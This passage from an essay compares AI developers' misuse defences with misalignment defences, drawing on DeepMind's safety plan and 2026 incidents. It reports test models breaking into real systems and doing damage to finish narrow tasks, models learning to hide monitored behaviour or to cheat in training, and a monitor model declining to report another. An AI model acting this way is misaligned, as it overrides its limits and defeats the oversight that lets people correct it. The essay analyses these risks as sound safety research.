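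Narayanan and Kapoor's argument still holds for phishing, political comments and most fraud. Better refusal training would not have revealed the dating-app fraud that Anthropic found in 2026, because each of its thousands of chats looked like ordinary role-play. But the developer's investigators deserve only part of the credit under this argument, since Narayanan and Kapoor expect the best defences to be where the attack arrives, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses. On that view, an investigator at OpenAI is most useful when they pass information to the people who run those defences.

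They also predicted that developers would avoid searching thoroughly for dangerous abilities, since a company that found some would have to admit releasing a product useful to attackers. This prediction has held up less well, as OpenAI announced that Astra had reached its "Critical" level for hacking, and Anthropic kept Mythos from the general public for a similar reason.

### Separate plans, shared tools

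In Google DeepMind's safety plan, Shah and colleagues set out separate defences against misuse and misalignment, but many of the tools are the same:

| Tool | Against misuse | Against misalignment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitoring | Detect a user who is trying to reach a dangerous ability | Detect harmful actions by the model, with a cheap monitor that passes suspicious cases to a better one |
| Access control | Limit powerful models to vetted users | Limit what the model itself can reach, as with an employee the company doesn't trust |
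| Red-teaming | Testers act as malicious users | Testers prompt or retrain the model to attempt harm, then see whether the defences stop it |
| Argument that the system is safe | The model lacks the ability, or testers couldn't get past the safeguards | The model lacks the ability, or the company would notice and stop the harm |

In the second row of the table, the model itself may be the source of harm, which changes how far a developer can trust its tools. In its self-assessment, Anthropic has Claude report on the conversation it has just had. This is a reasonable way to catch a fraudster, but much less reasonable if the danger is Claude itself. Shah and colleagues warn that an AI monitor might also be misaligned and choose not to report another model.

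Another difference is that a developer can improve its misuse classifiers by training them on every jailbreak it finds, but if it uses a monitor's alerts to train the main model, that model may learn to hide the flagged behaviour rather than stop it.

Supporters of operational work can still argue that it now helps with both problems, because monitoring built for misuse can also catch agents that misbehave. The events of 2026 only partly support this. The Claude models that broke into real systems during tests were running without their cyber safeguards, which Anthropic had left off to measure what the models could do, so the misuse classifiers could not have caught them. Anthropic doesn't report that any other misuse monitor caught them, and it had reviewed most such tests only by sampling transcripts afterwards.

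After the incidents, Anthropic built a classifier to detect when a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, which is much the same method as stopping a dangerous answer partway through. Anthropic then had to modify it for use during training so that the model wouldn't learn to evade it.

Experience from misuse work therefore carries over better than the finished systems do. Human errors carry over too. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, a habit familiar to people who review abuse reports, where most alarms are wrong.

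### The case against

A sceptic who accepts all this may still think developers favour misuse work for the wrong reasons. Banning a fraudster protects the company's reputation and pleases its customers, while alignment research may reveal that the product isn't ready to sell. Focusing on misuse also shifts blame from the company to malicious users. Strauss and colleagues complain that companies' occasional disclosures of risk deal almost entirely with such users and ignore the harm that ordinary, profitable use can do.

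That last criticism is fair. OpenAI can describe a Russian propagandist in detail and take credit for the ban, but a report on how its own design choices harmed ordinary users would be much more awkward to publish. Still, work that suits a company's interests can also be necessary, as when banks fight fraud. The threat reports have also included cases that embarrassed the developer, especially GTG-1002.

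The sceptic also objects that none of this makes a model more trustworthy. That is largely true, but the objection would be stronger if alignment could also solve misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think many current alignment techniques may instead increase the risk of misuse. If they are right, progress in alignment will make safeguards against misuse more necessary.

Another worry is that misuse work takes talented people away from alignment, but this depends on the role. Anthropic wanted its investigators to know SQL and Python and to have tracked criminals on the dark web, and few alignment researchers would qualify. The two fields are more likely to compete for computing power and for researchers such as Sharma, who could work on either problem. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic moved researchers from pretraining and reinforcement learning to safeguards and security. Some of their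 previous work may have mattered for alignment, since flawed reinforcement learning was teaching models to cheat, but Anthropic doesn't describe the move as a cut to its alignment research.

Critics use the word *safetywashing* for activity that makes an organisation look concerned about safety without making anyone much safer. AlgoSoc (2023) applied the term to the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park. The term is harder to apply to threat-intelligence teams, because they close criminals' accounts. It fits better when a company offers a long list of disrupted operations as proof that its AI is under control.

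The break-ins during Anthropic's tests show why such a list can't prove that. No malicious user was involved, so there was no account to ban. Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models. The models seem to have explained away signs that they had reached the real internet, and they would do damage there to complete a narrow task.
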